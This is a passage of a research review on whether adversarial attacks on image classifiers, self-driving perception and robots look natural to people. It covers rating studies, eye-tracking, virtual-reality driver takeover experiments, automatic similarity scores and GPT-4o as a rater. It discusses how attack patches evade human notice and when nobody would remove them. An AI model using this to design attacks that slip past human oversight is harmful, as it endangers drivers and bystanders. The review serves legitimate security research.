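To choose the group size and the limit of 0.2, the researchers drew random groups of 50 from the participants in each of the first three experiments, 50 million times per experiment. The average rating of real photographs in these groups never differed from the overall average by more than 0.2 points. But those experiments had only 61 to 74 participants, so the groups overlapped heavily. Correcting for the overlap suggests that the averages of entirely new groups would vary at least almost twice as much. The limit is also based on chance variation in ratings, not on the smallest difference that would make someone suspicious. Both points would matter for an attack that came close to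 passing.

### All six attacks failed

In six experiments, 346 people gave 34,600 ratings. The table shows each attack's average ratings and its attack success rate, which here means the share of photographs it altered so that the classifier mislabeled them.

| Attack | How it changes the image | Real photographs | Altered photographs | Gap | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 8% |
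| ACA | Diffusion model | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 43% |
| SemAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 14% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 45% |
| cAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 31% |
| NCF | Colour | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 92% |

Even the smallest gap was more than five times the permitted 0.2, so the exact choice of limit did not affect the outcome. The attack that fooled the classifier most often was the easiest for people to spot, and the one that fooled it least often was the hardest. The attacks in between followed a less regular order, and Fazlija and colleagues found no overall correlation between how often an attack fooled the classifier and how often it fooled people. Newer methods did not always look better. SemAdv, which shifts an image's colours, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model.

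The attacks may look more natural against other classifiers. The researchers chose one trained to resist small pixel changes, so the attacks probably had to make larger ones. The recolouring by NCF and cAdv was more conspicuous in this study than in the example images their designers published, although the designers may have picked their best examples.

The ratings of the real photographs also varied. People rated them about 1, or "probably real", in four of the experiments, but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP's images and 0.72 alongside ACA's. Participants in those two experiments also took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. People seem to have become more suspicious of all the images when some fakes were harder to identify. Reporting only the altered images' scores would hide this, which is another reason to include unaltered images.

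### Rating, choosing and detecting

PAN and SCOOTER both used five-point scales, but their questions differ too much for scores to be converted from one to the other. In other studies, people choose or rank instead. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) had 114 people rank sets of three patches from most to least natural. Some participants ranked a generated patch above a real image.

The wording of the question matters as much as its format. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) ran one study asking which camouflage best matched a reference area and another asking which edited vehicle looked most natural. A car that perfectly matches the gravel beneath it would do well on the first question but could still look unnatural.

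| Task | Example | What the answers can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one image | PAN | How far an attack falls short of a harmless scene | Whether a low score means suspicion or dislike |
| Choose or rank | *Diffusion to Confusion* | Which attack looks better, even if the difference is small | Whether any of them looks natural |
| Find the altered image | Dutta and Zhang's study | Whether people who are looking for a change can see it | Whether they would notice it unprompted, or mind |

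SCOOTER combines two of these approaches by asking a detection question and letting people say how sure they are. Its results also show how a choice task could mislead. If viewers had only been asked to choose the most realistic of the six attacks, AdvPP would probably have won easily, and its designers could have reported that most people preferred it, even though its average rating was halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified".

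Detection questions have the opposite bias, because they tell people that an attack may be present. Dutta and Zhang's participants rarely found the altered image in a pair, but a few called both images adversarial, which Dutta and Zhang attributed to suspicion built up over repeated comparisons. Someone walking through a hotel lobby gets no such warning. The most relevant outcome for a physical attack on a robot is whether that person notices the object, finds it odd and does something about it, and none of the three tasks measures all of this.

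### From simulated cars to indoor robots

Wang and colleagues' 2025 survey of safety in embodied navigation cites PAN as a source of naturalness data, though PAN contains only cars. No later dataset of human ratings for navigation scenes seems to have appeared, at least among preprints. Studies of attacks on navigating agents have instead relied on evidence such as the side-by-side pictures from Chen and colleagues, the automatic similarity score in *AdvNav*, and the argument in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* that its lighting resembles normal household use.

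PAN's results may not hold indoors, partly because its participants were young, came from one campus and rated cars they had never seen before. A resident knows what belongs in a room and has far longer than 2.5 seconds to look at it. But the participants had been told to judge each image, whereas residents and visitors are usually busy with something else. These differences would shift the ratings in opposite directions, so it isn't possible to say whether PAN's ratings are too high or too low for a home.

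How natural an adversarial picture looks also depends on its setting. Cars seldom have cats or cartoon characters on them, but many living rooms have pictures on the wall. An adversarial picture in a frame might score much closer to a harmless one than any of PAN's cars did. The same picture might do worse stuck to a toilet or a television, where Chen and colleagues put their patches. The study with 28 people supports the idea that the object changes the judgement, but it included only cars, so its results don't show which pictures would look natural on which furniture.

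People indoors also come much closer than 5 m, the nearest viewing distance in PAN, where attacks looked less natural from nearby. But how much viewers can make out depends on the pattern's size in their field of view. A picture 20 cm wide seen from 2 m looks as large as one 1 m wide seen from 10 m, so PAN's distances can't be applied directly to a smaller object in a room.

Even on roads, PAN's views differ from a bystander's. If the supplement's pitch angles are measured from the horizontal, the lowest camera pointed down at 22.5°, while a person standing 5 m from a car looks down at only about 10°. Li and colleagues also stuck printed patterns on a toy car, took 504 photographs of it in their laboratory, and had people rate the photographs in the same way. They left a detailed comparison with the ratings of simulated images to future work, so it is still unclear how closely a simulated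 car's score matches a real object's.

PAN's method would transfer to indoor scenes more easily than its numerical results. Researchers could place an adversarial poster and an ordinary one in the same spot, show both from several places where people would stand, and recruit some viewers who know the room. If each person saw only one of the posters, they could not identify the attack by comparing the two. The study would need about 190 people for each poster to measure the difference in average rating to within 0.2 points, with the same assumed spread of 1 point and one rating per person.

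## Eye-tracking and driver-behaviour studies

Researchers who collect naturalness ratings ask people for a judgement that a passer-by might never make. Eye trackers instead record where people look, and driving experiments record whether they act on what they see. Nearly all of this evidence concerns cars, but it still helps to test an assumption behind most natural-looking attacks, that people will notice an odd object and do something about it.

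### How an eye tracker turns gaze into a map

Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eyes and film the reflections. The user first looks at a few points in known positions so the software can match reflections to gaze directions. In the PAN study of attacks on simulated cars, a tracker in front of the screen recorded about 60 gaze points a second, or about 150 for each image.

Eyes do not glide over a picture. They rest on one place for a moment (a fixation) and then jump to another (a saccade). Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Avara*, a virtual-reality driving experiment, separated the two by speed:

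1. The software divides the distance between two successive gaze points by the time between them.
2. If the speed is below a threshold, the software labels the point as part of a fixation. Otherwise it labels the point as part of a saccade.
3. If a supposed saccade lasts less than 75 milliseconds, the software treats it as noise and relabels it as part of a fixation.

The third step stops a brief tracking error from splitting one long fixation into two short ones. But many real saccades are also shorter than 75 milliseconds, and the published procedure has no check on how far the eye moved. The step may therefore join some separate fixations and overstate the average fixation length.

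A virtual-reality headset has no fixed screen on which to plot gaze, so Ma and colleagues' software extended a line from the eye in the direction of gaze until it met the plane of a road sign, then checked whether that point lay within the sign's four corners.

A gaze saliency map combines many fixations in one image. For a fixation at position $g_i$, the map's value is highest at $g_i$ and fades with distance:

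$$S(p) = \sum_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|p-g_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $p$ is a position in the image and $\sigma$ sets the width of the blur. The map has high values where there were many fixations. It does not preserve the order in which people looked at things.

### Gaze and naturalness in PAN

Li and colleagues calculated two measures from PAN's saliency maps. One is how centralised the gaze was, measured by the standard deviation of the map's values. The other is how much of it fell on the vehicle:

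$$F = \sum_p S(p)\,V(p)$$

where $V(p)$ is 1 on the vehicle and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose an image has four equal parts and the car fills two of them. If each part receives 25% of the gaze, the standard deviation is 0 and $F$ is 0.5. If one of the car's two parts receives 70% and the other three parts of the image receive 10% each, the standard deviation rises to 0.26 and $F$ to 0.8. Staring at a pattern on a car door therefore tends to raise both measures.

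Attacks looked less natural when gaze was more centralised and when more of it fell on the vehicle. Li and colleagues report p < .001 for the vehicle result. For the centralised-gaze result, they give p < .001 in their introduction but p < .05 in their results section. They do not report the size of either difference in the main paper, so it is unclear how well gaze would predict a naturalness rating.

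Distance may explain part of the link between gaze and naturalness ratings. A car 5 m away fills more of the image than one 10 m away, so more gaze is likely to land on it, and PAN's participants also rated nearer cars as less natural. The one-way test that Li and colleagues used does not control for distance.

The DAS attack was designed to evade human attention, but it produced no distinctive gaze pattern compared with the other attacks (p = 0.967 on average). There is no sign that DAS diverted anyone's eyes, although this doesn't prove that the gaze patterns were identical.

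Li and colleagues nevertheless suggest designing patterns that make gaze less centralised or draw it away from the vehicle, to make attacks look more natural. The correlation does not show that this would work. People may stare at a pattern because it looks wrong, and if so, drawing their gaze elsewhere would not make it look any better when they did see it. Anything eye-catching enough to draw their gaze away might also look odd itself. A direct test would leave the car unchanged, add something distracting elsewhere in the scene, and check whether the car's naturalness rating rose.

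A distraction might stop people from noticing the pattern even if the rating did not rise. That would make the attack less perceptible without making it more natural.

The participants' task also affected where they looked. They had to judge one picture of a car after another, so they had good reason to inspect the car, whereas someone crossing a car park may be looking for a space or reading a phone. Gaze can also mean different things in different tasks. Merkle, Sirbu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Invariance-Based Adversarial Examples*, recorded the gaze of 25 people as they classified images, and used the recordings to design alterations that change what people see but not the model's answer. In that task, a long look at part of an image more likely meant that it helped the person classify the image than that it seemed suspicious.

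Question wording can reduce this problem but not remove it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) asked viewers whether an image was likely to appear in daily life, to avoid suggesting that somebody had tampered with it, but they were still studying a picture of a sign because a researcher had shown it to them.

### Driving past altered stop signs in virtual reality

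Ma and colleagues put participants in a virtual car that could drive itself but needed a driver ready to take over. The advertisement described the study as a test of how easy such a car was to operate, and did not mention attacks.

The car drove at 30 mph through a suburb with no other traffic and passed three junctions in a fixed order. The first had a normal stop sign, the second a sign dirtied with something harmless such as mud or paint, and the third an adversarial sign. The researchers programmed the car to stop at the first two and drive past the third, as if the attack had worked. They did not run a real sign detector.

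The adversarial sign had eight versions. Six came from four physical attacks: RP2, which alters parts of the sign's surface; SLAP, which projects a pattern onto it; a shadow attack at three strengths; and an attack labelled FTE3. The other two came from FGSM, a digital attack, at two strengths.

The researchers calculated the average length of drivers' fixations, asked the drivers to rate each sign from 1 (normal as usual) to 5 (very abnormal), and recorded whether they took control with a hand-held controller.

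| Measure | Dirty sign | Adversarial sign |
|---|---|---|
| Average fixation | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Rated abnormality | 2.28 | 3.60 |
| Takeover | 0.16 | 0.69 |

All three measures rose sharply at the adversarial sign. The comparison with the dirty sign suggests that drivers were not responding to just any mark on a sign.

The fixation values may not be in seconds. Ma and colleagues say they rescaled the measures so that the lowest value became roughly 0 and the highest 1, although the abnormality ratings are plainly still on the original scale. If the fixation values were rescaled, the rise from 0.16 to 0.37 does not mean fixations became 2.3 times as long. If the shortest average fixation were 0.1 seconds and the longest 1.1, for example, the two values would correspond to 0.26 and 0.47 seconds, a rise of about 80%.

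Fixation length had a correlation of 0.56 with rated abnormality, so differences in one measure account for about 31% (0.56 squared) of the variation in the other. Average saccade length showed no such link. The correlation supports using fixations as a rough sign of awareness. However, participants could watch a recording of their drive while they filled in the survey, so some ratings may reflect odd signs that they noticed only in the replay.

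Ma and colleagues judged 5% of the self-reports unreliable, in some cases because drivers' answers contradicted their actions. They removed outliers before the later analyses to make the measures more consistent. This may have removed real errors, but it also removed some of the evidence that the measures disagree.

### Did drivers react to the sign or to the car?

The adversarial sign differed from the other two in its appearance, its position and the car's behaviour. Any of these could have made drivers look longer or take over.

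In a pilot study with eight people, the adversarial sign came second. Many participants were surprised when the car failed to stop, and became more cautious at the next junction. The researchers then moved the adversarial sign to the end so that this caution would not affect the results for the dirty sign. But this meant that every driver had practised watching signs and using the controller at two junctions before reaching the adversarial sign.

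The effect of the car's behaviour is harder to separate from the effect of the sign's appearance. A driver who realises the car is about to run a stop sign may well stare at the sign whatever is printed on it. Drivers also have little reason to take over from a car that is already braking, which could help explain why takeovers were so rare at the dirty sign.

The timing of each takeover would help to settle this. The virtual car braked at 10 metres per second squared, so from 30 mph (13.4 m/s) it needed

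$$\frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 10} \approx 9\ \text{m}$$

to stop. A car that does not brake covers those 9 m in about 0.7 seconds. If the car normally braked as late as it could, drivers who waited to see whether it would brake had less than a second before they reached the sign. Its failure to stop could therefore explain late takeovers better than early ones. Ma and colleagues do not report early and late takeovers separately. They also define the takeover measure in one place as the share of drivers who acted before the sign, and in another as the time of braking before or after it.

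A better test would use four groups of drivers, one for each combination of a clean or altered sign and a car that stops or drives on. If people stared just as long at a clean sign that the car ignored as at an altered one, the car's behaviour would explain the result. In a real attack the altered sign and the misbehaving car occur together, so the original experiment may still give a fair idea of the total response, but it can't show how much of that response came from the sign's appearance.

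In a second pilot study, many people began to brake when they saw a red octagon in the distance, then paid little attention to its surface as they got closer. The researchers therefore made the adversarial sign easier to see by brightening the scene and reducing the speed from 45 to 30 mph. Drivers on a dim road or at higher speed might well notice less.

### Before and after a lesson about attacks

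After the first drive, Ma and colleagues showed participants examples of adversarial signs and explained how such attacks work and what they can do to a self-driving car. The participants then drove again, with an adversarial sign they had not seen in the lesson or on the first drive. The number who took over at the adversarial sign rose from 37 (42%) on the first drive to 57 (64%) on the second.

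The lesson probably helped, but the drivers had also already seen the car drive through the third junction, and the second drive repeated the same sequence. The questionnaire about the first drive asked whether they had noticed anything unusual about the signs or the car, which was a further hint if they answered it before driving again. No group drove twice without the lesson, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 22-point rise came from the lesson. Even with these advantages, 36% of drivers did not take over on the second drive.

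The numbers in the paper also conflict. Ma and colleagues refer to 60 participants in the introduction but describe recruiting 89, and later report that 91 people completed the first drive and 89 the second. They report that after the lesson, 75 people correctly identified the junction where the car misbehaved and 5 did not, which leaves 9 of the 89 unaccounted for.

The takeover figures are harder to reconcile. The overall rate before the lesson was 42%, but the rates by type of attack were 81% for the shadow attack, 70% for FGSM, 58% for FTE3 and 52% for SLAP, with no figure in the text for RP2. If equal numbers of people saw each of the first seven signs, the average for those signs would be about 70%, close to the 0.69 in the table. For the overall rate to be 42%, about 40% of all participants would have had to see the RP2 sign and none of them take over. The 42% and the 0.69 probably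 come from different selections of the data, but the paper does not explain the difference.

The comparison between attacks is also weak because the sample is small. If 89 people were divided evenly among eight signs, only about 11 would see each one, so a single driver could change a sign's takeover rate by 9 percentage points.

Still, the results suggest that looking at an attack does not always lead a driver to act. SLAP was among the attacks with the longest fixations and highest abnormality ratings, yet it had the lowest reported takeover rate. One driver took over near a shadow attack because the sign seemed to have a black hole in it, and guessed that the sign was broken. Another slowed down to get a better look. One person took over at every junction because they distrusted self-driving cars, so a takeover does not always mean that the driver noticed anything.

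After the first drive, 57 drivers correctly reported that the car had behaved strangely at the third junction, but only 37 had taken over there. At least 20 drivers therefore recognised the problem, during or after the drive, without taking over at that junction.

### Drivers who noticed a change but did not suspect an attack

In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) asked how people explain what they see. They showed 100 American car owners pictures of a normal and an altered stop sign, and of a clean road and one with an adversarial patch that looks like dirt. The participants, who did not know that the study involved attacks, agreed less strongly that the altered images showed a clear stop sign or clear lane lines, so they noticed a difference. They were also less sure that a self-driving car would cope with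 the altered sign, but they overestimated how well it would handle the patched road.

Each participant then watched one of two 11-second videos of a simulated car under attack. Of the 43 people who saw the car swerve on the dirty road and hit a truck, 28 blamed an error or confusion in the AI and 24 mentioned the condition of the road. Several thought the patch was ice or water. In the other video, the car overshot an altered stop sign, but 54 of the 57 viewers said it had stopped. Only three described the sign as malicious. On average, neither group believed an attack was the cause.

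The sign's size, distance and angle in the video could have made the alteration hard to see, which may partly explain the stop-sign result. Still, Zhang and colleagues expect drivers on a real road would probably miss such attacks or assume the marks did not matter. The dirty-road result is stronger evidence, because viewers saw both the patch and the crash and yet had an innocent explanation.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) found something similar when it surveyed drivers about road patches and scratches without telling them that the study was about security. Most did not think a dirty patch was too difficult for an automatic lane-keeping system to handle. The drivers considered patches from the attack's two less conspicuous settings as harmless as ordinary clean ones.

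A patch can therefore be plainly visible, and even look bad, without arousing suspicion. Drivers have seen many dirty roads and damaged signs, most of which had nothing to do with an attack.

### Judging an attack from a parked car

In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a digital attack on OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The attack alters a small part of the camera image so that the car ahead seems farther away. Thirty people sat in the driver's seat of a parked car and watched recorded motorway scenes on the system's monitor. After each scene, they said whether they had noticed anything abnormal that would make them take control.

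More than 75% of participants would have taken over when the altered area contained random noise. None would have taken over after watching the video of the researchers' own attack at its two least visible settings, and fewer than 20% would have after seeing an enlarged still frame. This suggests that studies that use still images can overestimate how much people notice in a moving scene.

The participants also saw a still image of a physical attack from earlier research, a large printed patch on the back of a truck. This time, 80% said that they would take over. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people notice physical patches, but one image of one patch is weak evidence for such a general claim. They did not show a video of the patch or a truck with an ordinary advertisement. A driver might be wary of any truck with a strange picture on the back, or might ignore the patch after following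 the truck for ten minutes.

All of these answers were also hypothetical. The participants were in a parked car, so saying they would take over had no consequences, and being asked alerted them that something might be wrong. The digital patches appeared only on the monitor, so a driver watching the road would not see them. The paper also reports that 99% of participants preferred to look at the monitor while driving, which is impossible with 30 people, since 29 would be 97%.

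Drivers may also notice the attack too late to prevent a crash. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on a real car approaching a dummy vehicle, the collision came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds after the emergency warning, which is less than the 2.5 seconds they give as a driver's average reaction time.

In their simulations, the collision rate depended heavily on when the driver became suspicious. The simulated driver braked 2.5 seconds after any alarm, or after the average change in the altered area passed a set threshold. With a threshold of 15%, and automatic emergency braking switched off or misled by the same images, the attack caused a collision in 82.6% of runs. This fell to 20.4% with a threshold of 1%, and to zero with 0.5%. However, the simulated driver never dismissed a strange image as a glitch, which the people in Zhang and colleagues' study might have done.

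A warning from the car could help drivers who notice too little, provided the car detects that something is wrong. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, study "silent" failures, in which the system gives no warning. A successful attack on a camera is likely to be a failure of this kind. Li, Gao and colleagues, in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, report preliminary results from a driving simulator in which the benefit of explanations from the car seemed to depend on the type of attack.

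### Robots that nobody watches

PAN justifies studying naturalness on the grounds that people can easily identify and remove an attack that looks unnatural. The driver studies only partly support the claim that people easily identify such attacks. They did not test whether people remove them, because no participant had the chance to take down a sign, clean a road or report a patch.

For people to protect a robot, someone has to be present, see the adversarial object, think that it matters, and be able to stop the robot in time. A driver is well placed to do this, with a view of the road, a brake and responsibility for the car. If many drivers still fail to step in, a hotel guest who passes a delivery robot in a corridor is unlikely to do better, because the guest probably doesn't know where the robot is going or how to stop it.

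An indoor robot gives people more time to react. A car at 28 mph travels about 31 m during a 2.5-second reaction time, while a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 2.5 m. But the extra time helps only if someone is watching. A cleaning robot may work in an empty office at night, and many people run a robot vacuum while they are out.

A robot's failure may not attract attention either. A car that runs a stop sign has clearly done something wrong, but when a household robot can't find a cup, an owner who is used to such failures has little reason to look for a sticker. Iranmanesh and Liu's simulated robot failed at nearly all of its tasks even without misleading stickers.

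People could still protect an unwatched robot by removing the object between trips. A physical attack usually stays in place, so many people may see it. Suppose each passer-by has an independent 2% chance of removing or reporting a strange poster. After 100 people have passed, the chance that at least one has acted is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

But passers-by do not judge independently. If they all assume that the poster belongs to the building's owner, the hundredth person is no more likely to act than the first. People who know what should be there, such as a cleaner or a caretaker, are the most likely to remove it.

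How much an attacker gains from making a patch look natural therefore depends on how long the attack has to last. A patch meant to mislead a robot every day for a month has to look ordinary enough that a cleaner won't remove it. But a patch meant to disrupt a single trip through an empty building can work however strange it looks, as long as nobody arrives before the robot does. In that case the only likely safeguard is software that checks the robot's camera images or behaviour, and it may miss a patch that any person would find odd.

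## Automatic scores compared with human judgement

Measuring people's reactions to an attack is slow and costly. The 126 participants who rated PAN's simulated cars received $15 each, or about $1,900 in total, and a SCOOTER study of a single attack costs about £215. Software that designs a pattern may also produce thousands of versions, too many to ask volunteers about each one. Researchers therefore want an automatic score that predicts what people would say.

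### Comparing two rankings

To test such a score, researchers usually check whether it puts images in the same order as people do. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{n} d_n^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

$N$ is the number of images, and $d_n$ is the difference between image $n$'s rank in people's ratings and its rank in the automatic score. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no consistent relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Suppose people rate five images, and two automatic scores rank them as follows:

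| Image | Average human rating | Human rank | Rank by score A | Rank by score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

For score A, the squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho$ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Score B ranks three images correctly but swaps the first and fourth, so its squared differences add up to 18 and $\rho$ is only 0.1. Of the ten possible pairs of images, score A puts eight in the right order and score B puts five, the number expected by chance.

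In a large collection where both human ratings and automatic scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.46 means the scores put about 66% of pairs in the same order as the human ratings, and a correlation of 0.75 means about 78%.

### Pixel distance, SSIM and LPIPS

The most common scores compare an altered image with its original. Pixel distance adds up the differences between pixels in the same position, and PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is a version of it that rises as the images become more alike. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small areas in the same position and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a neural network and measures how far apart their features are, so a lower value means the images are more alike.

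Papers on attacks still use these scores in place of human judgement. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) calculated SSIM, LPIPS and several similar scores "to assess human imperceptibility", and concluded from them that its digital attack remained stealthy.

On PAN, human ratings correlated at 0.4573 with SSIM, 0.3560 with PSNR and 0.1056 with LPIPS. Li and colleagues consider SSIM the best of the existing scores, but they advise against using SSIM or LPIPS to measure the naturalness of physical attacks. LPIPS should correlate negatively with naturalness unless its scale is reversed. Li and colleagues don't say whether they reversed it, but a correlation this small is negligible in either direction.

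They suggest that adversarial patterns corrupt the features that scores like LPIPS depend on, much as they disrupt the robot's own network. The variant E-LPIPS, which applies random transformations to the images to resist this, did better, at 0.3990. This fits their explanation, but SSIM, which uses no neural network, did better still.

Changes that look natural also lower these scores. SSIM fell when Irshad and colleagues added heavier simulated wear to road signs, as it would if a clean sign really rusted.

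Fazlija and colleagues found similarly weak agreement when they compared 15 such scores with SCOOTER's ratings of digitally altered photographs. The highest correlation for any score and attack was 0.459, and most were below 0.3. SSIM's correlation was only 0.071 for the colour-shifting attack SemAdv. The agreement is weak partly because some images had only one or two ratings. But AdvPP's images had about ten each, and the highest correlation for that attack was still only 0.097.

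Other scores compare a whole collection of altered images with a collection of real ones. When Fazlija and colleagues combined several of these with a few other measures, NCF scored best of the six attacks, although people had found it the easiest to spot. NCF recolours a photograph but leaves most of its content in place, so the strange colours may have little effect on scores that mainly compare content.

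### Image scores and drivers' reactions

Scores can also be compared with what people do. In their virtual-reality driving study, Ma and colleagues calculated rank correlations between four image scores and three measures of drivers' awareness of altered stop signs. Two of the scores, $L_1$ and $L_2$, are pixel distances, and $L_2$ gives extra weight to large changes. PSD (perturbation sensitivity distance) also accounts for how visible a change is likely to be. ASS (average structural similarity) is based on the same idea as SSIM.

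| | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | PSD | ASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sign if the score reflects awareness | + | + | + | − |
| Average fixation length | −0.11 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Self-reported abnormality | −0.25 | −0.39 | −0.36 | −0.54 |
| Takeover | 0.43 | −0.18 | −0.02 | 0.13 |

Only four of the twelve correlations have the expected sign. Ma and colleagues conclude that the usual scores do not capture what drivers perceive.

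The self-report row looks suspicious. Since 5 meant "very abnormal", larger changes should have produced higher ratings, yet all three difference scores correlate negatively with them. $L_2$ rises with fixation length and falls with reported abnormality, even though fixation length and reported abnormality rose together in the same study.

A reversed rating scale in this one analysis would explain the contradiction. Ma and colleagues also describe ASS at one point as a measure of dissimilarity. If they had reversed both scales, nine of the twelve signs would be as expected. The paper doesn't show whether they did. The takeover row is ambiguous too, because a higher value means more awareness if the figure is a share of drivers but less awareness if it is a braking time.

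Even if the direction of every correlation were corrected, the evidence would be thin, because the study had only eight adversarial signs. If each sign counts as one data point, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be unlikely to be due to chance, and none of the twelve correlations comes close.

### How Dual Prior Alignment learns from people

Li and colleagues tried to improve on these scores by training a network on PAN's ratings and gaze maps. Their method, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA), does not require an unaltered original for comparison.

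An image network first turns picture $x$ into a list of features. For each rating level $\ell$ from 1 to 5, DPA also learns a prototype, a list of features typical of pictures at that level. This imitates the vague standard that some participants said they had developed for each rating. DPA calculates the similarity $c_\ell$ between the picture's features and each prototype, on a scale from −1 to 1, and converts the five similarities into probabilities:

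$$p_\ell = \frac{e^{c_\ell}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{c_j}}$$

During training, a first loss compares these probabilities with $r_\ell$, the share of people who chose each level:

$$L_R = \sum_{\ell=1}^{5} p_\ell \ln\frac{p_\ell}{r_\ell}$$

The loss is zero when the predicted spread of ratings matches the actual spread. An average alone would hide how much viewers disagree. If everyone rates one car 3, while half the viewers rate another car 1 and the other half rate it 5, both cars average 3.

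A second loss compares where the network "looks" with where people looked:

$$L_A = \|A - S\|^2$$

Here $A$ is a map of the image areas that most influenced the network's probabilities, and $S$ is the gaze saliency map. Li and colleagues added this loss because other networks often based their predictions on irrelevant background details.

The final score is the average rating that the probabilities imply:

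$$\hat y = \sum_{\ell=1}^{5} \ell\, p_\ell$$

If DPA assigns probabilities of 10%, 35%, 35%, 15% and 5% to the five levels, the score is 0.1 + 0.7 + 1.05 + 0.6 + 0.25, or 2.7. A third loss penalises the squared difference between this score and the actual average rating, and training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses.

### How well DPA predicts ratings

The table shows rank correlations with human ratings in three tests. "Best rival" refers to the strongest of the other methods, most of which were also trained on PAN.

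| Test images | DPA | Best rival | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN, same kinds of surface as in training | 0.7501 | 0.7253 (HyperIQA) | 0.4573 |
| PAN, a kind of surface left out of training | 0.5468 | 0.4925 (ResNet-50) | 0.4573 |
| 504 photographs of a toy car | 0.4283 | 0.3951 (HyperIQA) | 0.3594 |

Most of DPA's success in the first test comes from training on PAN's data. HyperIQA, a general image-quality network, had a correlation with human judgement of 0.1639 before training on PAN and 0.7253 afterwards. DPA's design added another 0.025. Li and colleagues report that DPA outperforms the best existing method by 64%, but that method, SSIM, was not trained on PAN.

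In the first and easiest test, Li and colleagues set aside a tenth of the images, about 270, but don't say how they chose them. If they chose at random, DPA had probably been trained on images of the same patterns from nearby camera angles. With so few test images, a different selection might well have erased its lead over HyperIQA.

The second test, described in Li and colleagues' supplement, is closer to what a researcher with a new attack needs. They trained DPA on six of the seven car surfaces, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this for each surface. DPA's advantage over SSIM shrank from 0.29 to 0.09.

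The third test used the toy-car photographs, a set called PAN-phys. With a correlation of 0.4283, DPA would put about 65% of pairs in the right order, compared with 78% in the first test. The photographs differed from the simulated images in many ways, including the car, the rooms and the camera, so the test can't show which difference caused the decline.

### What the gaze data add

Li and colleagues trained versions of DPA without some of its losses to see how much each contributed. With neither the rating-spread loss nor the gaze loss, the correlation was 0.6916. The gaze loss alone raised it to 0.7121, the rating-spread loss alone to 0.7154, and both together to 0.7501. Gaze data therefore added 0.02 to 0.035, enough to put at most one or two more pairs in every hundred in the right order.

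Using the gaze loss alone raised the similarity between the network's attention and people's gaze from 0.21 to 0.61, on a scale with a maximum of 1. So a network can learn to attend to roughly the same places as people without becoming much better at predicting their ratings. The improvement in prediction is small for the effort, since the researchers needed an eye tracker and had to discard 28% of the gaze recordings. They did not report whether gaze data helped more with unfamiliar attacks or real photographs, where better attention might matter most.

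### GPT-4o as a substitute for participants

A general vision-language model can rate photographs without being trained on ratings. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o written instructions based on those for SCOOTER's participants and asked it to rate each photograph on the same scale, from −2 to +2. The ratings would have cost about $4.90 even for an attack that succeeded on every photograph.

GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs positively. The table shows the share of altered photographs it rated negatively, and the gap between the average ratings of real and altered photographs.

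| Attack | Altered photographs flagged by GPT-4o | Gap, GPT-4o | Gap, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 95% | 3.31 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | 90% | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| SemAdv | 89% | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 89% | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 61% | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 29% | 1.31 | 1.11 |

GPT-4o consistently flagged four of the six attacks but struggled with ACA and AdvPP, the two with the smallest gaps in people's ratings. On average, people rated AdvPP's images as slightly more likely to be modified than real (−0.52), while GPT-4o rated them as slightly more likely to be real (+0.50). Fazlija and colleagues recommend the model only as a preliminary screen, which seems right. A designer can skip the human study if GPT-4o flags most of an attack's images, because people probably will too, but otherwise still needs to run one.

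The model was better at ranking the attacks than at deciding which images looked real. When the attacks were ranked by the size of the gap, it put the three most convincing in the same order as people did, and the rank correlation across all six was 0.83. A newer model might detect more of AdvPP's images, but researchers would have to check it against human judgements again.

### "Human preference" data from a model

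*Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o's assessments to design UYE, a vehicle camouflage intended to fool detectors without looking suspicious to people.

They first asked 20 volunteers to rate cars with seven kinds of camouflage, and GPT-4o to rate the same images. With a plain prompt, the model's average scores for the seven had a correlation of 0.60 with people's. With a prompt that contained examples and told the model to reason step by step, the correlation rose to 0.93. (This is Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line.)

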